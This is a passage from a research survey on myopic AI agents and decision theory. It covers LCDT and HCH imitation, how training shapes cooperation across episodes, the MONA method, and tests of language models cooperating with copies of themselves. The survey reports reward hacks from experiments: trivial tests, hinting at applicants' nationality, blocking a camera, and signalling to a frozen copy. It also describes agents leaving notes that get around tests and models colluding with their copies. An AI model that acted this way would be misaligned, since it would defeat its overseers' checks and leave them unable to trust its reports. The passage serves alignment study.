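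An LCDT agent also has no reason to make people easier to predict. Suppose it is predicting a series of texts that depend partly on what a user writes. An honest prediction scores 0.8 now, with an expected score of 0.6 on the next text. A manipulative prediction scores 0.7 now but pushes the user towards more predictable questions, which raises the expected next score to 0.9. A CDT agent that values both scores prefers the manipulative prediction, by 1.6 to 1.4. An LCDT agent, in its model, cuts the causal link from its prediction to the user's next decision. It therefore expects the same later score either way and makes the honest prediction.

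Shimi gave two reasons for preferring this to simpler methods. Ordinary imitation learning needs examples of the behaviour it copies, and nobody can record HCH's behaviour. Developers could instead try to infer HCH's goals and build an agent to pursue them, but Shimi expected that agent to exploit errors in the inferred goals and perhaps become deceptive.

Shimi and Hubinger also expected an LCDT imitator to be easier to understand than a network trained to act like HCH, because it would need an explicit model of HCH. Joe Collman doubted this. The agent only has to run its model, so it could apply its decision rule to an opaque program that outputs HCH's answers. Shimi thought a competitive agent would need a more detailed causal model, in which developers could at least tell which part represented the person. Collman agreed that such a model would make the agent easier to understand but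 said that LCDT itself contributed little to this. His objection seems right, because LCDT requires the causal model to mark decisions but doesn't require the rest of it to be readable.

### Agents inside the simulation

Collman's more serious objection was that an accurate simulation of HCH would probably contain agents. The imitator would have to decide how to run them, and LCDT would make it decide badly.

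Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for matching HCH and can give its simulated people either the full question or a one-line summary. The full question gives a 90% chance of a match, but the extra computing time lowers the reward by 0.05. The summary gives a 60% chance. The full question is therefore better, with an expected reward of 0.85 against 0.6. But an LCDT agent assumes that its choice can't affect the simulated people's decisions, so it forecasts the same decisions whichever version it sends. If its prior gives equal weight to sending each version, it expects a 75% chance of a match in both cases. The full question then looks worse, at 0.7 against 0.75, so the agent sends the summary.

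Hubinger first replied that an LCDT agent can still adjust its own answer to match HCH's. Collman accepted this, but pointed out that it doesn't help the agent improve the simulation it uses to find the answer. Hubinger agreed that Collman was "pointing at a real concern with LCDT". He stressed that the difficulty comes from running agents internally, not from having the goal of imitating one. An LCDT imitator would try to avoid running agents internally. Hubinger thought this could make it safer, but that an efficient simulation without internal agents might be impossible.

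Collman wasn't convinced that an LCDT agent could predict HCH without creating other agents. A program that gives the same output as an agent for every input also behaves as an agent, whatever its parts look like. A test that didn't identify such a program as an agent might also miss a person whom the LCDT agent had modelled as a collection of nerve cells, and LCDT would then give that person no protection. Collman accepted that predicting HCH on a narrow task might be possible without creating an agent. That would keep the proposal usable for some purposes, but HCH is attractive mainly because it could answer very broad questions.

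Collman also tried giving agents ranks, so that an LCDT agent would cut its links to every agent except LCDT agents of a higher rank. The agent could then manage some internal helpers sensibly. He doubted this would work, partly because the agent might still create other agents by accident. Hubinger hoped that a better account of how to divide one decision into many smaller computations would help, and noted that every theory based on CDT needs one.

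### Whether HCH deserves the trust

An honest imitator of a deceptive process produces deceptive answers. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception, and their post acknowledges that a deceptive HCH might be hard to tell from an honest one. Shimi saw some benefit from LCDT even if HCH were deceptive, because the imitator would have no reason to hide its internal model of the deceiver. Developers who could read that model might discover the deception, though they would have to read it before acting on the answer.

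Koen Holtman worried that if the agent's model of a person is slightly wrong, the errors may grow because HCH uses that model repeatedly. For example, if each simulated person had a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, a process with 364 people would have less than a 3% chance of avoiding all such mistakes, although some people might catch others' mistakes. Holtman also wondered whether the simulated people would realise what they were and take revenge. Collman thought the errors might be manageable if the model accounted for its own unreliability, because the process would then accumulate uncertainty instead of false confidence.

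### Whether myopia is easier to specify than obedience

Hubinger soon made myopic imitation part of a larger plan. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, which he wrote as evhub (2021), describes how developers might align systems built with existing machine-learning methods. They would first identify a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never deceive. They would then get a model into that class before it was capable of deception, and keep it there during further training. Hubinger's best guess for this class was myopic agents, such as LCDT agents.

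Eliezer Yudkowsky called the first step the "cat-belling problem", after the fable in which mice agree to put a bell on the cat but none can do it. He was thinking of tasks such as designing microscopic machines that have to work for days. On his view, a design that reliably succeeds must come from reasoning about distant consequences, and it doesn't matter whether the system doing that reasoning looks like HCH on the inside.

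Hubinger agreed that the agent would have to reason about consequences, but said it would do so only to find the action closest to HCH's. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the general tendency to seek power and resources disappears when an agent's goal concerns its actions and observations instead of the state of the world. Hubinger added that, besides having such a goal, the agent must refuse acausal trades, keep its decision theory, and avoid creating non-myopic agents. He offered LCDT as proof that a design could meet all these conditions.

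Another commenter, dxu, presented what they took to be Yudkowsky's view as a dilemma. An imitation good enough to reproduce HCH's useful planning would also reproduce any deception HCH engaged in, and a worse imitation would lose the planning along with the deception. Hubinger's answer was to imitate something that isn't deceptive. He thought HCH was probably safe but not capable enough for the hardest tasks, which would need a more powerful target. This addresses the concern that the imitator would add deception of its own, but someone would still have to find a target that is both capable enough and not deceptive, which is most of the original problem.

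Yudkowsky also argued that imperfect copies of a trustworthy person would become deadly if people used them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed about models that merely behave like the person during training, but his plan requires a model whose actual goal is to match its target. He expected the hardest step to be checking whether a model belonged to the right class.

The researcher Richard Ngo asked why anyone should expect this goal to be easier to produce than the goal of doing what people want. An imitator of HCH has to work with HCH's long-term goals anyway, so it might simply adopt them. Hubinger replied that developers could already build myopic optimisers if they didn't mind poor performance, but couldn't build an optimiser that obeys people at any level of ability. He also argued that LCDT reduces the task of specifying myopia to that of specifying what an agent is. If *K*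 is the length of the shortest description of something, this amounts to

*K*(myopia) ≤ *K*(agent) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the rest of LCDT's rule. A shorter description matters because Hubinger expected training to favour simple models.

The bound partly supports his view, since obedience requires the concept of an agent and also a description of particular agents and what they want. But the bound covers only the decision rule. The imitator also needs a goal, and describing HCH means describing a person, so the full comparison with obedience is closer than the formula suggests. The bound is also of little use if the agent can't do its task, and Collman said in the same thread that he expected LCDT to be "too broken to do anything useful" because of the agents inside the simulation. Hubinger didn't reply to Collman there, or to Ngo, who had asked which myopic optimisers Hubinger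 meant.

Hubinger didn't expect the eventual solution to look much like LCDT, because the concept of an agent takes too long to specify. He hoped to find a more natural class of agents by studying those whose goals concern only their outputs.

### Predicting people instead of HCH

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops a related plan for large language models. Developers would treat the model as a predictor of the world and give it evidence of a situation in which people had done useful work, such as years of safety research. The model would then predict what those people wrote. The plan assumes that the model is myopic.

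The target is now people who might exist, and the plan can achieve only what some conceivable group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues were generally pessimistic about using predictors to approximate HCH, because this means training a model on its own outputs or feeding them back to it. A year of research that appears overnight looks more like an AI's work than people's, so the model might start predicting what a dangerous AI would write. They still thought some version could conceivably work.

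The argument that prediction is a relatively easy goal to instil doesn't rely on the concept of an agent. A capable model needs a detailed picture of the world anyway, and once it has one, "predict the next piece of text" takes very little extra information to specify, far less than human preferences would. But the model must also represent how its data reaches it. The simplest way may be to consider every possible source, including simulations, which would expose it to anthropic capture.

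Myopia doesn't stop a predictor from making self-fulfilling prophecies. If traders act on a model's forecasts, a forecast that a share price will fall can cause the sales that make it fall. A predictor that cares only about its current forecast still has a reason to choose the one most likely to make itself true. Removing the model from the world it predicts may not help if similar models remain there, because the model could treat their outputs as correlated with its own and choose a forecast that comes true if they all make it.

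Hubinger and colleagues mention LCDT as one possible remedy. CDT would make the predictor ignore the acausal effects of its forecasts, and LCDT would also make it ignore their direct influence on other agents. In the share example, the predictor would plan as if its forecast didn't affect the traders, so it would have no incentive to choose a self-fulfilling one. Its forecast might also be wrong, because it wouldn't account for the sales the forecast caused. But Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictive model learns, and they aren't sure that a predictor has anything worth calling a decision theory.

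They also describe a danger much like the one Collman saw in simulated agents. To make a hard prediction, a model might search through many possible programs and run one that has harmful goals. An aligned agent would try to avoid this because it would care about the harm, but a pure predictor cares only about its prediction. LCDT wouldn't give the predictor a reason to avoid it either. As Collman had argued, an agent that is completely indifferent to influencing other agents seems unable to reliably avoid creating them.

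## Whether training removes or rewards cooperation across episodes

Developers can't easily choose which decision theory a trained model uses, but the training algorithm may favour one. Suppose an agent gives up reward in its own episode to increase the reward in another. An algorithm that compares single actions will tend to remove this behaviour, while one that compares whole agents can strengthen it.

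### What a policy-gradient update reinforces

Policy-gradient algorithms, a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, make an action more likely if the reward that followed it was better than usual. The simplest version, REINFORCE, shows what this does in the button problem. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the agent's probability *p* of pressing, along a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the agent's predecessor pressed with probability *p*′. The average change in θ after an episode is proportional to

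*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − 10*p*′) − (−10*p*′)] = *p*(1 − *p*)

The square brackets contain the average reward after pressing minus the average reward after refraining. The predecessor's behaviour lowers both averages by the same amount, so it cancels out and the average update always favours pressing. For example, if both agents press half the time, the average reward is −4 after pressing and −5 after refraining.

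Yet an agent that presses with probability *p* in every episode averages *p* − 10*p* = −9*p*, so an algorithm that followed the slope of this average would train it not to press. REINFORCE instead compares actions that the agent takes under one policy. Once the policy is fixed, a random choice in one episode carries no information about the choice in another, so, like a CDT agent, the algorithm doesn't account for the correlation between episodes. In Redwood Research's post on fitness-seekers, Alex Mallen likewise writes that reinforcement learning in theory selects for CDT agents.

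However, the pressure is very weak when the agent rarely presses. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for an agent that presses half the time, but about 0.001 for one that presses once in a thousand episodes. If the agent never presses, the algorithm has no press to reinforce, so this kind of training can't remove the sacrifice.

All this depends on where an episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, what people normally call an episode in training, from the incentivised episode, roughly the period over which training actively pressures the model to optimise. Mallen notes that a model which does some work and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it has gone through two episodes, even if everything happens in one transcript. Work from several transcripts can also belong to one episode if it determines a shared reward. A developer who wants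 an agent to care only about its current episode therefore has to know which rewards reinforce which actions, and may not be able to tell this from where a conversation or task begins and ends.

Carlsmith also expects training to penalise goals that extend beyond the episode whenever they lead the model to sacrifice reward within it, at least until the model understands how its training works. A model that understands this can deliberately get high reward to protect a long-term goal, which leaves no lost reward for training to penalise.

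### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on a game much like the button problem. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

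Each defection gains the agent 1/2 now and loses it 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The algorithms were set to count only the immediate reward, so they were supposed to produce agents that defect, and a learner that mostly cooperated failed the test.

Plain REINFORCE passed almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, randomly varies settings such as the learning rate, and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth of learners with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward, and the ranking used only the reward from the last round of each interval. Yet learners in large populations often came to cooperate. In tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation increased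 with larger populations and shorter intervals.

The paper uses a population of five learners to explain how this can happen even when selection follows every round. All five cooperate and get 0 until one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2, so a copy of it replaces one of the others. In the next round, the copy also gets 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector gets −1/2 because it defected in the previous round. Soon both defectors get −1/2 while the three cooperators still get 0. Cooperators then replace the defectors one at a time, and a few rounds later all five are cooperating again. Selection favors cooperators after the first round of defection because earlier defection lowers the defectors' later rewards.

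Krueger and colleagues suspected that the cooperation had two causes. The first is that selection can reward results over more than one round. To check this, they replaced the copying step with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over each interval. The learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. The second is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous move, so a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and will be better off for it. An EDT agent reasons in the same way, but here the selection process acts on the correlation without any learner reasoning about it.

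To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. The learners usually chose the action with the higher estimate but explored with probability 0.1. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same persistent behaviour. They had given each learner one artificial memory of getting −1/2 for defecting, and had it begin as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, every learner ended up defecting.

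The reward table suggests how cooperation lasted in the cooperative runs. While a learner is mostly cooperating, its occasional defections earn 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting until it switches. Several defections in a row then earn −1/2 each, so the estimate falls and the learner returns to cooperating. The estimates mix results from both stretches, so the estimate for cooperating includes the higher rewards that come from having cooperated in the previous episode. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, they were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

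Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment so that each one's move affects the learner that takes its place. A cooperator then helps a competitor instead of its own later self. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE in most cases, although populations of 10 with selection after every round still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no learner ended up mostly cooperating.

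Context swapping failed in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked the articles they saw returned more often. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by making its users more predictable. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users faster, and context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. The copies of the service became less alike, so a recommender that suited one set of users could be wrong for the next.

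The learners in the prisoner's dilemma had very few parameters and only two moves, so the results don't show how often a language model would learn to cooperate across episodes. They do show that a short-sighted reward isn't enough to prevent it. Developers who train several models and keep the best one also select among whole policies. A few such choices would exert much less selection pressure than thousands of rounds of copying, but they could still favour a model whose episodes help each other. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* cited these experiments as a reason to think that rewarding myopic behaviour probably wouldn't produce myopia reliably. The commenter preferred to train against signs of non-myopic reasoning inside the model, which would require knowing what such reasoning looks like.

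### What learners settle on when the environment predicts them

In the game above, the environment responds to what the agent did, but a predictor can respond directly to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how learning works in such cases. One example is a self-driving car that other drivers cut in front of because they know it to be cautious, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

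They consider value-based learners, which, like Q-learning, estimate how much reward each action brings. They assume that the learner eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. They prove that it can then settle only on a ratifiable policy, which means one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. In symbols, if *q* is the expected reward for an action under policy π, every action *a* that π ever takes must satisfy

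*q*(*a* | π) ≥ *q*(*b* | π) for every alternative *b*

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, the agent's own probability of taking one box. The opaque box holds 10 if full, and the transparent box holds 5. Taking one box then yields 10*p* on average and taking both yields 10*p* + 5, so taking both is better by 5 under any policy. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. But a policy's overall average is

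*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

which is 10 for an agent that always takes one box and 5 for one that always takes both. A learner that settles down in this environment therefore settles on the worst policy available. If the predecessor in the button problem presses with the agent's own probability *p*, pressing is likewise better by 1 under every policy, and always pressing is the only ratifiable one.

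Bell and colleagues' result depends on continued exploration. A learner that stops trying alternatives only needs accurate value estimates for the actions it still takes, so it could settle on always taking one box and never learn that taking both would have earned more. Policy-gradient training has the same limitation, because if an agent never presses the button, the algorithm can't reinforce pressing it.

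Some learners never settle on a policy. In one example, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the traveller will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't do that, so it keeps switching between cities. The cooperative Q-learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiment also couldn't settle. If one had kept cooperating, its exploratory defections would eventually have led it to defect. Bell and colleagues' theorem on convergence therefore doesn't rule out what those learners did.

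Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but the calculation for the button also applies to their version of Newcomb's problem. REINFORCE would compare 10*p* with 10*p* + 5 and make taking both boxes more likely. They also cite earlier studies in which learners assign values to whole policies rather than to actions. Those learners converge on the policy that is best according to EDT, so they take one box.

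A more recent design evaluates policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that considers a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy with the best guaranteed average reward across them. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent takes one box with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

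10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*)

This rises with *p* if α is above 0.55, and the agent did take one box above that accuracy. The threshold is the same as for an EDT agent in the button problem, because the prize is ten times the sacrifice in both. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment involves no learning and shows what the agent chooses when it already understands the problem. But if developers adopted such designs because they perform well against predictors, the designs could also bring back the cooperation across episodes that action-by-action training removes.

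### Checking training against the five requirements

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger wanted a dumb decision theory that would meet five requirements, such as defecting against copies of itself. A reader later commented on how far current training already pushes a model towards meeting them, assuming that the model seeks reward and isn't trying to protect its goals from change.

| Requirement | Effect of current training, according to the comment |
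|---|---|
| Defect against copies | Favours it, given relevant training environments |
| Cheat on deals (such as Parfit's hitchhiker) | Favours it, given relevant training environments |
| Ignore possible simulators | Favours it weakly or not at all |
| Refuse counterfactual muggings | Favours it, given relevant training environments |
| Never become or build another kind of agent | Hard to guarantee |

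In counterfactual mugging, whether training favours paying depends on whether it reinforces individual actions or selects among whole agents. When the coin lands in the agent's favour, the agent makes no choice, so there is no action to reinforce. It chooses only when the predictor asks for money, and paying then only reduces its reward, so a policy-gradient algorithm trains it not to pay. Selection among whole agents would favour those that pay, because they do better on average over both outcomes. The commenter therefore expected some collusion under population-based training, but not under current methods, provided that the training environments were similar enough to the situations in which agents might collude.

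Training can't directly teach a model to refuse to help other episodes if the model never faces that choice during training. The model may carry over a habit of defecting that it learned on other tasks, or it may reason about the new case with ideas it learned from text. If it starts to cooperate after developers stop training it, no further training will correct it.

The model's behavior then depends partly on how it thinks about training. Mallen distinguishes reward-seekers that always act as if they were in training from those that pursue reward less when they think they aren't. The first kind might go on defecting after deployment. Other motives would have more influence on the second kind, and could include a willingness to cooperate with its copies. Mallen notes that the first kind would do better during training, because it would never reduce its effort by mistake. But this advantage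 may be small if the model is rarely confident during training that training is over.

Training also doesn't discourage deals that raise an agent's reward or leave it unchanged. Suppose a programming agent can leave a note that helps later agents get around a test. If writing the note doesn't lower its own reward, policy-gradient training doesn't push it to stop. If the note also helps the agent later in the same episode, training may reinforce the habit.

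The last requirement is the least secure, because a model may change its goals by reflecting on them. The commenter expected long-term values to become dominant during a long chain of reasoning. Mallen's explanation is that a model has little reason to preserve a goal such as getting reward now, but does have reason to preserve even a weak long-term goal.

### Reward for the episode and return on the action

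A fitness-seeker, in Mallen's sense, is an AI whose goal is reward, reinforcement or being selected for deployment, with no further aim. One that wants reward on the episode treats all the actions in the episode as working towards the same total. One that wants return on the action cares only about what reinforces the particular action it is taking. The return at time *t* is the sum of later rewards, with each further step discounted by a factor γ:

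*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Language model training often gives a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return equals that reward, so the two kinds of agent behave identically and training can't distinguish them. Their interests diverge if training reinforces different actions by different standards. For example, some algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability, which can cause small conflicts within an episode. Discounting alone need not cause conflict, because under ordinary discounting the choice that maximizes the return from one step also maximizes the return from the step before.

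An agent that seeks return on the action is an extreme case of time-limited myopia. It might be safer than one that seeks reward on the episode, because it would struggle to take control from people with one action and would have less opportunity to plan collusion. Mallen thinks such an agent is less plausible if an action is a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step, because it would have so little computation for pursuing its own interests.

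But giving an agent shorter-term goals also creates more parties that might cooperate. An agent that takes 200 actions in an episode has one goal if it chooses them all to maximize the episode's reward, and up to 200 if it chooses each to maximize only that action's return. Whether the agent cooperates across steps depends on how it reasons at each step about its choices at the others.

### Approval in place of later reward

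Mallen suggests that developers could try to produce agents that seek return on the action by using Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *MONA* to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to get high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. For example, an agent might weaken a test early on and exploit it later.

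Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step for the rewards that come after it. MONA reinforces it only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

Ordinary training: *r*ₜ + expected later rewards

MONA: *r*ₜ + approvalₜ

The overseer bases the approval on how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be good. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivised episode is only one step long, even though the task is much longer.

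Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The proof uses a causal influence diagram, from which MONA removes the arrows that run from later rewards to the current step's objective. A MONA agent may still try to win approval by misleading the overseer.

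They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
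- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. In the artificial data, nationality determined the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same facts more or less favourably. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in the application didn't affect its performance.
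- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a simple grid world got 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the episode after the first. An ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These results are good evidence that cutting off later reward can prevent a hack the overseer can't see. But Farquhar and colleagues had built the hacks into the settings, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. The source of the approval also matters. When they based it on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model would make, the model learned to send hints to that copy, and the hack returned.

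MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. It can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a mistake. They proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and didn't recommend it for the systems of that time.

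### Correlated steps under MONA

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee what the model will do. A trained model might have motives that training never rewarded. Mallen similarly says that MONA favours agents that seek return on the action over those that seek reward on the episode, but may instead produce a mixture of other motives.

Even if the model did care only about the current step, the proof wouldn't show how it treats correlated choices, because the diagram represents only what an action causes. The button problem can also arise with steps in place of episodes. Suppose a task has many steps, and in each one the agent can give up 0.1 of its approval for that step to make the next step worth 0.5 more. A CDT agent that knows which step it is in has no reason to do this. An EDT agent would do it if it expected to make the same choice in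 neighbouring steps more than 60% of the time.

MONA would discourage that sacrifice during training. The help from the previous step arrives whatever the agent does now, so on average an update would reflect only the loss of 0.1. MONA would not discourage help that didn't reduce approval. In the programming task, trivial tests could earn as much approval as thorough ones, so a model with any reason to help its later step could have done so without being penalised.

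The overseer's reasoning can also make correlations matter again. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems*, points out that the behaviour of an agent that maximises an overseer's score depends on two decision theories: the one the agent uses to choose an action and the one the overseer uses to evaluate it. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who used EDT and couldn't see inside the opaque box would give taking one box the higher score. Even a CDT agent would then take one box, because doing so causes the higher score. Under MONA, an overseer who reasoned this way might approve a sacrifice because it was favourable evidence about what other steps or copies would do, and the agent would learn to make that sacrifice.

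## What tests of language models show

In theory, training that reinforces single actions pushes an agent towards CDT and away from cooperation across episodes. But language models also learn from human writing, including decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, and may apply those ideas in situations their later training never covered. Experiments give some evidence about which decision theory the models favour, whether they pursue reward, and whether they consider what happens after an episode ends.

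### Views on Newcomb's problem

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write many sets of test questions. Some tested whether a model would say it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and others whether it would say it would give up a short-term gain for a larger long-term one. Larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were generally more likely to choose one box and the long-term gain. The answers about long-term gain are weak evidence against time-limited myopia, because a model can state a preference for more money next year without giving up any reward in its own episode.

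Two years later, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which separates ability from attitude. An ability question has an answer that decision theorists agree on, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case. An attitude question asks what to do where they disagree. Attitudes differed considerably between models, but the models that did better on the ability questions tended to favour EDT. Anthropic found the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

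Developers who want an agent to use CDT therefore can't rely on greater capability to produce one. The evidence so far suggests that more capable models favor CDT less. But that evidence comes from answers to philosophical questions, and games are a somewhat better test because the model has to pick an action.

### Playing against a similar agent

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reason. They collected ten answers from each model at each of eleven similarity scores.

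| Model | With no score mentioned | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Goes from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions | Cooperates slightly more often |

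The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%. Whether an EDT agent would cooperate at those scores depends on what the score means. If a score of 70% means that the other player makes the same choice 70% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, an EDT agent cooperates only when the score is above 75%. The models more often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Under that assumption, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, where *b* is the score, so an EDT agent cooperates when the score is above 50%.

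Kundu and colleagues then raised the value of the other player's cooperation by 3 points in one version and 7 in another. The second version is very close to the button problem. A player gives up 1 point by cooperating and gains 9 if the other player cooperates, while an agent in the button problem gives up 1 by refraining and gains 10 if its predecessor refrained. By the same reasoning as before, the threshold falls to 20% in the first version and about 11% in the second. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did adjust, and cooperated almost every time once the score reached a point somewhere between 10% and 30%. GPT 5.4 mini still always defected.

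The models' written reasoning also looks like EDT. Another language model checked it for 17 possible justifications. Concern for the player's own payoff was important for every model at every score, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers at the highest score. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, as a CDT agent would. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show what determines a model's choice, but here the choices also shifted with the payoffs as the reasoning implies.

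Other results suggest that some models were responding to the word "similar" more than to any evidence of correlation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the instructions said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a later experiment, the instructions said the score came from comparing the players' answers on a test. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the "test" was die rolls or coin tosses, which have nothing to do with how the players reason. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score reached 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

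Models can also overestimate how alike they are. When Kundu and colleagues showed models each other's answers and explanations from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the models judged themselves highly similar even though their answers often differed. An EDT agent acts on the correlation it believes in, so this mistake could lead it to cooperate with a system that won't cooperate in return. An agent in training could likewise overestimate how similar it is to an agent from many updates earlier.

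### Told that they face themselves

A model seems more likely to learn that the other player is a copy of itself than to receive a similarity score. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that they were playing against copies of themselves, and had copies of each model play single games without communicating. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

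The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every type of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did less well in three of them, including the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored roughly 0.5. Most of the eleven smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Copies did worst when they needed to choose different actions, since two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same one. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in those games. This weakness wouldn't matter in the button problem, where every agent has to make the same choice.

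Every model in this experiment was told that it faced a copy, so the scores don't separate the effect of that information from a general willingness to cooperate. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared models with and without similar information, though it used older models. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and could put any number of them into a shared pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. They told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. In the first two studies the second description was false, because the opponent was a different model.

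The name changed contributions by up to 4 points, but not in a consistent direction. In the first study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 generally gave less to their supposed copies when told to prioritise the common good, and more when told to prioritise their own payoff. An EDT agent might give more to its copies, rather than less. When the instructions were reworded and did not ask for reasoning, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 generally gave less whichever goal they were told to prioritise. In a third study with four real copies in each game, Sonnet 4's contributions rose by up to about 2.5 points under the common-good instructions, and GPT-4o's did not change significantly.

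Repeated play also makes these results harder to interpret, because a player can contribute in the first round to encourage the others to contribute in the second, which is an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Kundu et al. and Sinishaw et al. used games played only once, which rules out this reason.

Whether a model cooperates may also depend more on how it expects the other player to reason than on whether that player is the same model. In a 2026 workshop paper cited by Kundu and colleagues, Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on this and not on whether the two players were the same model. If this holds more widely, telling an agent that its predecessor was "a different model" wouldn't reliably stop it from cooperating.

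Developers' choices also seem to affect how much models cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies across providers and model generations. Two models with the same decision theory could therefore act differently in a prisoner's dilemma because one was trained to be more accommodating.

### Whether models pursue reward

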